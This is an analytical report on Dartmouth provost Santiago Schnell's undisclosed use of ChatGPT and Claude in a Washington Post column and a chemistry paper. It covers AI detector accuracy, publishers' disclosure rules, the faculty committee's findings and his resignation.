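The University of Chicago gives its instructors access to Pangram but tells them that a result "in isolation, is not enough" to conclude that a student misused AI. Its *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* suggests comparing the work with the student's earlier writing and asking how the student produced it. The Dartmouth had done roughly this with Schnell.

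### Are detectors biased against non-native speakers?

The best-known evidence for Schnell's objection is a Stanford study by Weixin Liang, James Zou and others, which The Markup publicized in *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors flagged over 60% of the essays, according to Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*. Emi, who has an interest in the matter as Pangram's co-founder, criticizes the study's small sample but accepts that it showed a strong bias.

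He also explains why it happened. People still learning English tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so their writing is more predictable, and detectors based on perplexity treat predictable text as a sign of AI. Pangram was not among the seven detectors and doesn't use perplexity. GPTZero, which does use perplexity, now reports that it flags 1.1% of the same essays and marks another 6.6% as possible AI.

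The company reports far lower false positive rates for Pangram. It flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and eight of 25,021 texts by non-native writers. That is 0.032%, about three times the general rate of 0.01%. At the general rate, two or three errors would be expected, and eight would be unlikely by chance, although Emi calls the difference "not significantly higher". Pangram may well have had a real but tiny bias against non-native writers at that point. Masrour and colleagues reported a lower false positive rate on non-native English for the version released in May 2026.

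There is little independent evidence on how the detector performs with non-native writers. Jabarian and Imas did not report separate results for them, and Karr and colleagues state that they did not evaluate multilingual writers. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, describes one informal check of the related claim that detectors mistake careful African English for AI. A blogger called Cremieux ran 150 articles from the Pan African Review, all from before 2024, through Pangram, and it flagged none.

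Schnell is also very different from the students in the Stanford study. He took his doctorate at Oxford and had worked at American universities for more than twenty years. His objection would be much stronger if Pangram had also flagged his older writing in English. He had said that he used ChatGPT on the column, so he was not claiming that Pangram had mistaken unaided writing for AI. At most, bias could have inflated the estimate of how much ChatGPT contributed, and with error rates this low, probably not by much.

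A different version of the objection fits Schnell's case better. Non-native writers have more reason to ask an LLM to fix their English, and Emi notes, as do Karr and colleagues, that enough of this help will trigger a detector even when the ideas are the writer's own. Heavy language editing could have raised Schnell's score this way. Pangram's result would then have been correct about the wording, and whether Schnell had done anything wrong would depend on how much help his publishers allowed and what they required him to disclose.

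## What did the publishers require authors to disclose?

The journal ChemSystemsChem, which published Schnell's chemistry article, lets authors use AI if they disclose it. The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that they didn't use it. Schnell could have disclosed his AI use in the journal in a few sentences, but the Post might not have run his column if he had told them about it.

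### The journal

ChemSystemsChem is published by Wiley, a large academic publisher. *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) tells authors to use AI only as "a companion to their writing process, not a replacement". Submissions may contain AI-generated content, but authors must review it carefully, check the claims and citations, and make sure the final work reflects their own expertise and voice. They must also read the AI tool's terms of use, in case its maker claims rights over the text that would interfere with publication.

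Where authors disclose AI use depends on what they used it for. Manusights, a commercial site that advises researchers on journal submissions, summarizes Wiley's current guidance in a guide to Advanced Materials, another Wiley journal. Authors disclose help with drafting, editing, translation or formatting in the acknowledgments, and help with code or data analysis in the methods section. An AI-generated or AI-edited figure needs a note in its caption. In each case the author names the tool, gives its version or the date of access, and explains what it did. The committee found that Schnell had used Claude to edit text, fix code and draw figures. Under this guidance, an author who used an LLM for all three would have to disclose it in three places.

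This is a second-hand summary, and the guidance may have been less detailed when Schnell submitted his paper, but the basic duty was the same. According to the committee's report for Dartmouth College, the policies in force when he submitted the article, when the journal accepted it and when it appeared on September 16, 2026, all required authors to disclose this kind of AI use. Schnell had suggested that the publisher's requirement was new, but the committee traced it back to at least 2023.

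Wiley's threshold for disclosure is a little vague. Manusights's summary of the policy says that authors should document "substantive" use, so someone who only asked Claude to look for typos could argue that they didn't need to disclose it. But the same summary lists editing and even formatting among the uses to acknowledge. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Author responsibilities* is less ambiguous and requires a clear description of any use of AI in producing any part of a manuscript. Dartmouth's expectations for students are similar, and its sample acknowledgments include one for proofreading.

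### Why journals allow AI but not as an author

Scholarly publishers generally refuse to list an LLM as an author, even when they let it write part of the paper. Their reasons have little to do with who wrote the sentences.

*Notice to Authors*, Wiley's instructions for another journal, gives several of these reasons and cites the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct. An LLM can't start original research without human direction, be held accountable for the published work, or legally own copyright or sign it over to a publisher. The Royal Society of Chemistry adds that an LLM can't consent to publication or understand a conflict of interest.

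In science, an author is responsible for the paper. If another laboratory can't reproduce a result, an author has to explain why and, if necessary, retract the article. A person can do that for a paragraph Claude drafted, provided he has checked it. So the publishers' reasons for refusing to list an LLM as an author don't require them to ban researchers from using one.

One good reason to make researchers disclose AI use is that AI can introduce errors that a reader would want to look for. An LLM that fixes a script may change what the script calculates, and a reviewer who knows an LLM was used can check the code more closely. The case for disclosing help with English is weaker, because rewording a sentence usually doesn't change the chemistry it describes. But an LLM asked to make a sentence clearer can make it claim more than the data support, and the author may not notice.

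Schnell accepted responsibility for the final text, but that doesn't replace disclosing the use of AI. The Royal Society of Chemistry requires authors to do both.

### The Washington Post

Albergotti reported that the Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". This is stricter than a disclosure rule, because a writer who had any help from ChatGPT can't truthfully confirm it, even if he is willing to describe the help.

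Taken literally, the declaration is much too broad. "Editing software" would include a word processor's spell-checker, which probably few columns in the Post have avoided. "Manipulated" is also an odd word for an essay and better suits a photograph. Writers may well agree to such a sweeping statement as boilerplate. That might excuse someone who had only corrected his spelling, but it is a poor excuse for using ChatGPT, since the declaration explicitly mentions artificial intelligence.

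An author who used AI and doesn't tell ChemSystemsChem has omitted a required disclosure, while a guest writer who used AI and gives the Post its confirmation has made a false statement. The committee's instructions covered both kinds of violation, since Beilock had asked whether Schnell met the "AI use and/or disclosure requirements" of his publishers.

If Schnell had told the Post about ChatGPT, the editors could have turned the column down, made an exception for it, or asked for an earlier version. He said he had written the essay before he gave it to ChatGPT, so he should have had a draft that met the rule, or could have gone back to one. Any awkward English in it need not have been a serious obstacle, since he said the Post's editors went through several rounds of changes anyway.

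The Post's ban creates a bad incentive. A columnist who admits that an LLM polished his prose risks losing the column, while one who keeps quiet probably won't be caught unless somebody runs the text through a detector. A scientist who discloses the same thing will probably still get his paper published.

### Other newspapers

The Post's rule was strict but not unusual. In August 2026, after the Wall Street Journal defended Druckenmiller's column, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who replied was willing to follow the Journal. Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wanted opinions "crafted and honed by humans. Period."

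Abu-Fadel's account doesn't give the number of replies. An editor who was relaxed about AI would also have had little reason to say so that week, so the survey probably makes newspapers look more united than they are. The account itself ends with a note disclosing that AI drafted it and human editors then revised it.

The replies show that editors who reject AI-written columns still disagree about how much help a writer may have. The table compares some of their rules with those of the papers already discussed. The New York Times entry relies on *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which describes the paper's policies without quoting them.

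| Newspaper | What it tells guest writers | May AI reword the writer's own draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Confirm that no AI or editing software created or manipulated the submission | No |
| New York Times | Don't use generative AI | No |
| Financial Times | Don't use AI in the writing process | No |
| USA Today | Use AI for nothing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks | No |
| Los Angeles Times | AI is fine for research and reporting, but submissions may not contain generated text | Probably not |
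| The Oregonian | AI may not generate the argument or the draft | Probably |
| Wall Street Journal | The argument must be the writer's own, and the writer must have the standing to make it | Yes |

USA Today would have allowed Schnell to use AI to check grammar, as he described to Semafor, but not to refine arguments. If his account was complete, the Wall Street Journal would not have objected to the column, and The Oregonian might not have either.

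Helen Jung of The Oregonian gave the best argument for leniency. She thought it would be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI when newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and public officials. A ban on AI alone favors people who can afford a human ghostwriter. It is also harder on people who, like Schnell, write in a second language.

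Paul Gigot of the Wall Street Journal made a similar comparison. He suspected that Druckenmiller's human staff had helped with his earlier columns and that AI had helped with this one. Gigot was much stricter with his own staff. In a column that Roush (2026) quotes in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, he wrote that everything they publish must be original work and that they may not let AI draft a column or editorial. He said readers needed to know that the staff were not "subcontracting" their ideas or prose to a machine. He thought the question was "more complicated" for outside contributors.

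Gigot's distinction makes some sense. People read a staff columnist partly for the writing, but they read Druckenmiller on bonds because he has made a lot of money trading them. A provost writing about cheating is closer to Druckenmiller. But Wall Street Journal readers can't tell which rule applies to a column unless they know that the writer is an outsider and that outsiders may use AI. A line at the foot of the column would solve this with little effort from the paper.

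### Enforcement and compliance

Newspapers mostly have to trust what guest writers say about their AI use. Megan Schrader told Nieman Lab that the Denver Post screens letters and columns with a Grammarly detector, but that she was certain the paper had unknowingly published AI-written material. Grammarly is better known for editing software, which the Washington Post's declaration also rules out. Jung had tried detectors and didn't find them especially reliable. Brandon McGinley, who used to edit the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's editorial page, said he and his one colleague had gone by "gut".

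A case at the New York Times shows how hard it is to enforce a ban once a writer denies using AI. On November 25, four weeks after Schnell's resignation, the Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted Pangram results that rated over 70% of the text as AI-generated, and Harrison Dupré, reporting for the news site Futurism, got the same result. Several of Alpert's other recent articles scored over 90%. Alpert said he had not used AI to write any of them and was "fully aware" of the paper's policies. Like Schnell, he pointed out that the newspaper's editors had revised the piece several times.

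Pangram's scores don't establish how Alpert wrote the essay, and an editor can't simply demand his chat logs. Dartmouth's committee did have logs of Schnell's chats with Claude, because he had used it through a college account. Those logs covered his work on the journal article, but he had named ChatGPT as the tool he used for the column, and the committee did not get the logs from his personal accounts.

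Voluntary disclosure seems to be rare in newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* includes a manual check of 100 articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use, and only five disclosed it. GPTZero disagreed with roughly a fifth of Pangram's AI labels. Even if a fifth of the 100 articles were entirely human-written, the five disclosures would be only about 6% of the remaining 80.

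The sample covers newspaper articles in general, so it doesn't measure how guest columnists or chemists behave. The other 95 articles didn't necessarily break a rule, since a newspaper may use AI without having promised to disclose it. The study suggests the problem is larger on the opinion pages. Among articles in the Post, the Times and the Wall Street Journal, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. Politicians may use AI more than most contributors. Abu-Fadel reports that when the news outlet New York Focus tested 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians, Pangram flagged most of them as at least partly AI-generated. In Semafor's test of guest columns in the three national papers, Pangram flagged about one in six.

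A newspaper that bans AI is also likely to have a very low disclosure rate. If the editors enforce the ban, writers who admit to using AI don't get published, so any AI-assisted columns it publishes will come from writers who didn't disclose it.

### After publication

A publisher can add a disclosure after an article is published, as the Financial Times did with Hausmann's column. In August the Post would not discuss its flagged columns, including Schnell's.

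Schnell himself emailed ChemSystemsChem on October 6, 2026, twenty days after the article appeared and while the committee was at work. He disclosed that he had used ChatGPT but did not mention Claude. He said he had used ChatGPT to help with language and exposition, review his Python code and its documentation, and check that the manuscript, supporting information and figures were consistent.

If the journal printed such a statement with the article, and the statement was complete, future readers would get most of the information that a disclosure at submission would have given them. It would come too late for the peer reviewers, who judged the paper without knowing that an LLM had been used on the text and the code.

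## What did the faculty committee find?

The committee concluded that Schnell broke the rules of ChemSystemsChem and the Washington Post, and that he was not forthcoming about his use of AI. It found that he used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing, a weaker claim than that AI wrote it. It reached no conclusion about most of what he published as provost.

### The members and their independence

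Four of the committee's five members teach at Dartmouth. David Kotz, the chair, and Hany Farid are computer scientists, and Farid's research includes detecting faked images. Peter Orner directs the creative writing program, and Lindsay Whaley chairs the linguistics department. The fifth, Odette Harris, is a professor at Stanford's medical school and a Dartmouth trustee.

Beilock's October message to the Dartmouth community called the committee "independent, faculty-led". Faculty did lead it, but whether it was independent depends on whether that means independent of Schnell or of Beilock.

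The special committee was somewhat independent of Schnell because it answered to Beilock. Dartmouth College's *Organizational Chart* (2025) lists Research Integrity within the provost's division, so an ordinary complaint about his research might have gone to people who worked for him. But the four Dartmouth professors on the committee were still reviewing someone with power over their departments, since the provost's office manages the college's budget and supports its faculty, according to Dartmouth College's *Office of the Provost*.

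Kotz was Schnell's immediate predecessor as provost, but there is no sign that the college pushed him out, which might have made him resent his replacement. He had held the job since 2021 and agreed to stay an extra year, according to Dartmouth College's *Preparing for a Provost Transition*. He didn't oppose AI either. As provost in 2023, he encouraged professors to set their own rules for generative AI in their courses and said the college had chosen to avoid "blanket and broad policies" (as quoted in The Dartmouth's *College encourages professors to establish GenAI guidelines* (2023)).

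The committee was less independent of Beilock. She convened it and set its questions, and she had announced Schnell's appointment the year before. Kotz had been provost for the first two years of her presidency, and she praised his "calm, steady leadership" in Dartmouth College's *Announcing Dartmouth’s Next Provost* (2025). These ties could have tilted the review either way, because a president might want to save someone she had hired or to end a controversy quickly. Much of the evidence was in Schnell's own words, which any other committee would also have read.

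### Four questions and at least 30 writings

Beilock had publicly promised a review of Schnell's AI use "measured against the criteria of the publications" to which he submitted his work. Her instructions to the committee also covered his honesty and the college's own policies. They asked:

1. Did Schnell meet his publishers' requirements on using AI and disclosing it?
2. How did he use AI in his academic and published writing?
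3. Was he honest about his AI use?
4. Would his AI use violate Dartmouth policy?

The questions applied to everything Schnell had published since his appointment began in July 2025, at least 30 writings. His CV listed another seven as forthcoming. Beilock wanted answers by October 21, which was 26 days after she convened the committee. Its members would have had to review more than one piece a day, and they decided that a complete review was impossible. Their report is dated October 27.

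The committee narrowed the list to writings of which Schnell was the sole or lead author. It then focused on those where the publisher had a rule on AI when he submitted the piece, records indicated that he had used AI, and the published version disclosed this incompletely or not at all.

This was a sensible way to find clear violations quickly, but it can't show how common they were. An essay for a magazine with no AI rule would not have qualified. A paper he edited with ChatGPT on a personal account would probably have been missed too, unless he had mentioned it to someone. The conditions also excluded any article in which he fully disclosed his AI use. The committee found violations "in at least two instances", but this doesn't mean that it found only two in 30 writings and cleared the rest.

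### Why the committee relied on chat logs

Schnell handed over his Dartmouth laptop, and the committee read the logs of his Dartmouth Claude account. It also had his emails about his AI use. It did not run his writing through Pangram or any other AI tool, and its members wrote their report without AI.

Palmer (2026) noted in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* that experts say AI detectors can be unreliable. Even an accurate detector would have done little to answer Beilock's question about how Schnell used AI, while a chat log contains his requests. Schnell's objection that detectors are biased against non-native speakers doesn't apply to a log. It would also have been awkward for the college to judge its provost with software it discourages instructors from using on students.

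The Claude logs were limited as evidence because they covered so little of Schnell's work. They included only what he did through the college's account, and they presumably contain little from his first months as provost, since Dartmouth announced its partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The committee could have run all 30 writings through Pangram in an afternoon, but that would have produced only scores.

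Logs also don't show which of Claude's suggestions an author kept. Schnell could have asked Claude for a new paragraph and then not used it. To find out, someone would have to compare Claude's answers with the drafts and the published text.

### What Schnell asked Claude to do

The clearest evidence concerns "Reaction Acceleration: Reviving the second derivative in chemical kinetics", the article that ChemSystemsChem published on September 16, 2026. Chemists usually describe a reaction's speed by its rate, the first derivative of a substance's concentration with respect to time. The second derivative measures how quickly that rate changes, just as acceleration measures how quickly speed changes. For example, if a substance with concentration *c* breaks down so that d*c*/d*t* = −*kc*, where *k* is a constant, the second derivative is *k*²*c*.

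Schnell was the paper's only author, so no co-author could have used Claude or forgotten to disclose it. The journal's peer reviewers had asked for major revisions. According to the committee's report, he then used Claude to "substantially edit" the manuscript, troubleshoot errors in computer code and generate figures. The committee quoted five of his prompts.

In the most important of them, Schnell gave Claude the paper's source files and wrote: "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo." The repo, or repository, is where a project keeps its code. He also asked for any new figures and a list of the changes so that he could review them. He was therefore asking Claude to edit the manuscript itself, rather than just suggest changes for him to type in. His request for a list of changes fits his statements that he checked the final text before putting his name to it.

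It's unclear from the prompt who decided on "the corrections". If Schnell had worked out how to answer each of the reviewers' points and Claude only carried out his decisions, Claude's contribution was fairly mechanical. If Claude also came up with the corrections, it took part in the scientific revision.

Two other prompts asked for criticism. In one, Schnell told Claude to imagine it was a reviewer with expertise in nonlinear chemical dynamics and asked what its referee report would be. In the other, he asked whether it found any scientific problem or contradiction that should prevent him from submitting the paper. (The committee placed these prompts in the revision stage, so he presumably meant the revised version.) Scientists routinely ask colleagues for this kind of help, and a critique doesn't by itself put any of Claude's words in the article, but it is help with the science and not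 just the English.

In a routine prompt about a figure, Schnell asked Claude to remove a legend that repeated the caption and pointed out that the label "nominal 95%" overlapped a blue line. He was clearly checking Claude's output closely, but Wiley's guidance still calls for a note in the caption of such a figure.

In the remaining prompt, Schnell told Claude that he had made the corrections to the introduction and had "asked ChatGPT to write a version of the response", presumably the letter answering the reviewers. He enclosed ChatGPT's version, asked Claude to check it, and asked whether Claude would now change anything in its own version.

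The letter is harder to reconcile with his public account than the figure is. In September he told the student newspaper that he wrote his own drafts and that AI helped with language and organization. For the letter, he had asked ChatGPT to do the writing, although he may have given it detailed notes. The letter is also a marginal case for a disclosure rule, because many journals never publish such letters. But the editor and reviewers read it, and they would ordinarily take it as the author's own defense of his paper.

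The prompts contain small errors in English, such as "prevent me to submit it", which make it believable that Schnell wanted help with the language. None of the five specifically asks for that, but the committee chose these examples, and he may have made his language requests to ChatGPT. Without Claude's answers, readers can't judge how many sentences it changed and have to rely on the committee's description of the editing as substantial.

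### The missing disclosure

Schnell disclosed none of this when he submitted the article to ChemSystemsChem, and the published version had no disclosure either. He explained why in an email to Beilock on September 22, the day after The Dartmouth published its investigation and three days before the committee was formed.

He told her that he had been relying on author instructions from before 2025 and had revised the article "without checking the new instructions to the authors". He understood the new instructions to require disclosure only if an author had used AI to develop the paper, make substantive edits or translate it. "This wasn't the case," he wrote, "but a disclosure would have been the best approach."

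Schnell in effect offered two defenses, that he didn't know about the rule and that it didn't cover what he had done. The committee found no support for his claim that the requirement was new in 2025, because the publisher, Wiley, had required disclosure since at least 2023. Wiley may have changed its general policy before the journal's instructions changed, and Schnell may have correctly remembered the older instructions. That would make his mistake more innocent, but he would still have violated the rule, which was in force when he submitted the article. Even by his own dating, the new instructions had been out for more than eight months when the article appeared.

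His other defense depends on what counts as a substantive edit. The work in the logs included new figures, repairs to code, and corrections to the manuscript after major revisions. It is much harder to argue that these changes weren't substantive than it would be for a hundred corrected prepositions. Schnell's own version of the rule would probably have required him to disclose the edits to the manuscript.

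When Schnell emailed the journal on October 6, the committee had been working for eleven days. The table compares what he told Beilock and the journal with what the committee found in the Claude logs.

| | Email to Beilock, September 22 (as quoted by the committee) | Email to the journal, October 6 | Claude logs, as the committee described them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM** | None named | ChatGPT | Claude, with one prompt that also mentions ChatGPT |
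| **Text** | No substantive edits or translation | Help with language and exposition | Substantial editing |
| **Code** | Not mentioned | Review of Python code and its documentation | Troubleshooting of errors |
| **Figures** | Not mentioned | Checks for consistency with the text | Generation of figures |

The October email may be accurate about ChatGPT, but the committee couldn't check because it didn't have the ChatGPT logs. The email didn't mention Claude, which accounted for the heaviest AI use documented in the case. An editor who relied on the email would have thought that no LLM had produced any of the figures.

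Hiding his use of Claude would have been odd, because the account belonged to Dartmouth and was the easiest of his LLM accounts for the committee to inspect. Schnell may have been careless, or he may have thought of ChatGPT as the tool that mattered. But he wrote the email to supply a missing disclosure while a committee was examining his use of AI, so he had good reason to make it accurate.

### The Washington Post column

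The committee was firmer about the Post column. It found that Schnell had not told the paper he had used AI, and called this a "clear violation" of its policy.

The committee didn't have Schnell's ChatGPT logs, but even the limited help he described to Semafor in August was more than the Post allows.

Schnell's admission doesn't show how much of the column ChatGPT wrote, and the committee gave no estimate in its summary. Palmer's article went further, stating in its subheading that the logs helped the committee determine that Schnell "overused" AI, but none of Beilock's four questions was about how much AI would be too much. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News was more accurate in saying that he had used AI "to shape his writing".

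### Was Schnell honest about it?

Beilock had asked whether Schnell was honest, and the committee answered in its summary that he "was not forthcoming". This is milder than calling him a liar, because someone can fail to be forthcoming by leaving things out, even if everything he says is true.

The October email to the journal fits that description well. The September email to Beilock is more serious because the committee's evidence contradicts two claims Schnell made in it, that the disclosure requirement was recent and that the edits were not substantive. Schnell may not have been lying. He could have been wrong about the date, and authors probably tend to underestimate how much an editor, human or LLM, has changed. He had also admitted publicly to using AI since August, so he failed to be forthcoming only about how much he had used it and for what.

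The committee also complained of "insufficient cooperation". Schnell withheld the personal logs, did not make himself available for a meeting at the time the committee requested, and did not propose another time. The committee therefore made its findings without interviewing him about his recent writings. It acknowledged that its fact-finding was limited and that he might have had information to add.

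Schnell's refusal to cooperate is not evidence that the logs contained anything damaging, since there can be decent reasons to refuse. People use personal LLM accounts for private matters, and a lawyer might well advise a client in this position to say as little as possible. ABC News reported the day after the resignation was announced that Schnell was referring questions to his attorneys, but it isn't known whether they had advised him during the review.

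It did deprive him of his best chance to prove his account. He had always said that he supplied the ideas and the drafts and that AI only helped with the writing. If he had pasted a finished draft of the Post column into ChatGPT and asked it to improve a few paragraphs, the log would show that, and it would have been far more persuasive than another statement, particularly after the trouble over his email to the student newspaper.

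### Dartmouth's own policies

The committee found that Schnell "fell short of the standards" in three Dartmouth policies: the Code of Ethical Conduct, the Academic Honor Principle, and the medical school's policy on professionalism for faculty and staff. None of these policies is specifically about AI, so the finding doesn't mean that Dartmouth forbids its professors to write with an LLM.

The Academic Honor Principle was bound to attract the most attention, because students know it as the standard for their own work. In effect, the committee held Schnell to the principle behind the students' rules but not to the more detailed guidelines on AI in coursework, which its summary did not cite.

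Schnell was also an adjunct professor of biochemistry and cell biology and of biomedical data science, according to Dartmouth College. That is probably why the medical school's policy came up in a dispute about chemical kinetics and an opinion column.

The committee's "fell short" finding was an unfavorable advisory opinion, not a disciplinary verdict that Schnell had violated the honor code. Beilock had asked whether his conduct "would" constitute a violation, and the committee stated that it was not following the procedures for complaints under these policies or recommending any discipline. It sent the eight-page opinion to Beilock on Tuesday, October 27, and she made it public the next day.

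## How did the campus react, and how did the case end?

Some students and faculty wanted Beilock to fire Schnell. Palmer reported their demands in Inside Higher Ed on September 29, eight days after The Dartmouth published its investigation. They argued that he had violated the honor code, since students must acknowledge any generative AI they use in coursework. They also saw a double standard in how the college treated its provost. Schnell's assurance that AI had not replaced his judgment did little to stop their criticism, Palmer wrote in a later article.

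Schnell's use of AI was not unusual for a provost, since 71 percent of those in the Inside Higher Ed survey used it for some purpose in their work. But he had just published a newspaper column about students cheating with AI, which probably few other provosts had done.

Schnell also had little goodwill among professors who already distrusted AI. The Dartmouth (2026) reported that a majority of respondents to the college's May 2025 survey were "highly concerned" that generative AI might inhibit critical thinking, replace close reading and undermine academic integrity and writing. Some had later complained that the administration agreed to the Anthropic partnership without properly consulting them. A professor who held both views could easily think the provost's undisclosed use of AI confirmed them.

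It is hard to tell how many people wanted him gone, since Palmer wrote only of "some" students and faculty. Faculty leaders were preparing a vote of no confidence in him, which is the best sign that the opposition was serious.

### The president's response

Beilock announced the review on September 25 in a message titled "A Review and a Community Conversation on AI". Hughes (2026) reported in *Dartmouth provost Santiago Schnell resigns over AI use*, an article for the local Valley News, that she formed the committee after news reports had questioned Schnell's use of AI. Palmer described the committee as a response to the outcry on campus. The news reports and the outcry were probably both factors. Beilock convened the committee thirty days after Semafor's article and four days after the one in The Dartmouth, which suggests that the student newspaper mattered more than Semafor.

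The message said Schnell's writing would be measured against the criteria of the publications he had submitted it to. His critics were asking whether a student who had done the same would have been in trouble. Beilock's standard was easier to defend, because the publishers' rules clearly applied to him and the guidelines for coursework did not. But a finding that he had followed every publisher's rule would not have answered the complaint about a double standard.

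She also wrote that she expected senior leaders to hold themselves to the highest standards. That gave her some freedom to act even if Schnell had broken no publisher's rule. She repeated the sentence when she announced his resignation.

The "community conversation" in the title apparently referred to a meeting held in October, while the committee was still working. According to Beilock, nearly 400 people filled the Grand Ballroom of the Hanover Inn, a hotel beside the campus, to discuss AI in higher education. She wrote in her October 28 message that they had grappled with "difficult questions on the topic", but she did not describe what anyone said or mention whether Schnell came up. The turnout shows that people on campus cared about AI, but not whether they supported or opposed him.

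### The planned no-confidence vote

Schnell resigned on October 28, less than two weeks before he was due to face a no-confidence vote "from faculty leaders", Palmer reported. Her wording suggests that a representative body or group of leaders would vote, rather than the whole faculty, but it doesn't identify which one.

In a vote of no confidence, faculty members declare that they no longer trust an administrator to lead. It is a harsher reprimand than censure and usually comes with a request to resign, according to the Concord Monitor (2024). In 2024, Dartmouth's faculty took up a motion condemning Beilock for inviting the police to break up a student protest, which led to 89 arrests. The Faculty of Arts and Sciences censured her by 183 votes to 163, and she stayed in office.

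No-confidence votes generally can't remove anyone. Parry (2026), in *Cornell Approves No-Confidence Vote Amid Sexual Assault Controversy*, describes a non-binding vote that Cornell's Faculty Senate passed in November over the university's handling of sexual assault allegations. Only Cornell's trustees could dismiss the president or other administrators. A vote against Schnell would presumably also have been non-binding, leaving the decision about his job to Beilock and the trustees.

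A vote against him could still have made his position very difficult. A provost needs professors to serve on his committees and accept his decisions about money, and Schnell also needed them to go along with an AI program that many disliked. Such a vote would also have embarrassed Beilock if she had kept him on, especially after her own censure two years earlier.

At Cornell, opponents of the resolution argued that the faculty didn't have enough information to evaluate what the university had done. That objection would have been weaker at Dartmouth by November, because anyone voting on Schnell could have read the committee's report first.

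Schnell resigned before the faculty could vote on him. It is unclear whether they formally cancelled the vote or whether the prospect of it influenced his decision. He may have resigned solely because of the committee's findings, which had gone to Beilock the day before.

### The resignation

Beilock emailed the campus on Wednesday afternoon, October 28, to say that Schnell had stepped down "out of respect for his colleagues and the institution" and would also leave Dartmouth. "This was his decision," she wrote. She thanked him for his leadership and wished him well.

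The committee had not recommended any discipline, so Schnell was not resigning to comply with its report. Beilock said the decision was his, but she didn't say in her message whether she would have kept him as provost if he hadn't resigned, or whether they had discussed it.

Schnell gave up his faculty appointments as well as his post as provost. Administrators who step down often return to teaching, and his predecessor, David Kotz, had stayed on the faculty. Schnell's departure spared the college an argument over whether he should keep teaching students bound by the Academic Honor Principle after a committee found that he had fallen short of it.

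The message gave no terms for his departure, such as severance pay, a confidentiality agreement or the date his faculty appointments would end. It also did not mention the no-confidence vote.

When the Associated Press contacted Schnell, he referred questions to his attorneys, who did not immediately respond to an email, according to the AP story ABC News carried on October 29. So the account that he left voluntarily, out of respect for his colleagues, is Beilock's.

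In the same message, Beilock wrote that leaders had to "model the transparency and human judgment that we expect from our students and scholars". She thereby accepted the basic point behind the critics' charge of a double standard, that the college should hold a provost to what it asks of students, though she didn't say that Schnell had broken the students' rules. She showed no sign of retreating from AI, and wrote that keeping Dartmouth "at the forefront of AI" meant leading in a fast-changing environment.

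The next day, Dartmouth opened a conference, "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?", marking seventy years since the 1956 workshop on campus. Beilock had told the campus to expect both enthusiasts and people who questioned how AI was being used.

### Dartmouth after Schnell

Beilock appointed Matthew Delmont, a scholar of African American history and the civil rights movement, as interim provost through June 2028. His twenty-month term is longer than Schnell's time in the job and gives Dartmouth plenty of time to choose a permanent provost. Beilock's message did not announce a search.

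Delmont had been at Dartmouth since 2019 and was an associate dean when Beilock chose him. He had earlier advised her predecessor, Philip Hanlon, on faculty diversity. Michelle Warren, a professor of comparative literature, became interim associate dean in his place, according to Dartmouth's *Warren Named Interim Associate Dean for Interdisciplinary and International Studies* (2026).

One of Delmont's first public appearances as interim provost was at the AI conference, where he talked with students presenting their projects. In Dartmouth's *A Q&A With Interim Provost Matthew Delmont* (2026), published on November 6, he said his first job was "to provide stability" by keeping the regular work of the provost's office moving. He was particularly interested in improving internal communications across campus. He didn't connect this to Schnell or AI, but poor communication was one of the faculty's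 main complaints about the Anthropic partnership.

In her October message, Beilock wrote that the community still had to "establish shared AI norms" through discussion and debate. The message included no new rule on how professors or administrators may use AI in their own writing. On November 17, The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) reported that some scholars thought Dartmouth had lacked clear rules when it judged Schnell.

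## Did Schnell do wrong, and was the outcome fair?

Schnell should have told both publishers that he had used AI, and the reasons he gave Beilock for not telling the journal were weak. Showing that using AI was wrong in itself is much harder. People debating the case often mix up three possible wrongs: using AI, not disclosing it, and not being candid when someone asks. A chemist who has Claude redraw her figures and says so in the captions has used AI but hidden nothing. A columnist who forgets to say she used ChatGPT, but gives her editor a full account when he asks, has failed to disclose it but been candid.

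Schnell's defenders mostly argue that his use of AI was harmless, while his critics mostly object that he didn't disclose it. The charge that he wasn't candid comes mainly from the committee.

### Was the AI only an editor?

In his September statement to the student newspaper, which Palmer quotes, Schnell said that LLMs "do not identify the problem, design the research project" or guarantee valid results. He said they help with language and organization.

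Hendershott (2026) defended Schnell the same way in *Dartmouth Sacrifices Its Provost to the AI Panic*, published in the Catholic publication Crisis Magazine on November 30. She compared the AI to the copy editor of her ninth book, who corrected grammar, caught wrong dates and percentages, pointed out unclear arguments and partly revised some sentences. She wrote that she might have faced similar consequences if she had asked an AI for the same changes. In her view, nothing in the public record suggests that AI supplied Schnell's expertise, findings or judgment, and it served "primarily as an editor and not an author".

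The comparison may well fit the Washington Post column. Schnell said ChatGPT refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, which is roughly what the copy editor did. Pangram's score suggests heavier rewriting than that, but the ideas in a heavily rewritten column can still all be the author's.

It fits the ChemSystemsChem article less well, because Schnell asked Claude for several kinds of help. Claude's changes to the wording are the sort of editing Hendershott has in mind. The committee called them substantial, but human editors sometimes rewrite a manuscript heavily too. But copy editors don't debug the scripts behind a paper's results, where a mistake can change a reported number. They don't usually draw the figures either, although the one figure request that the committee quoted was for cosmetic changes.

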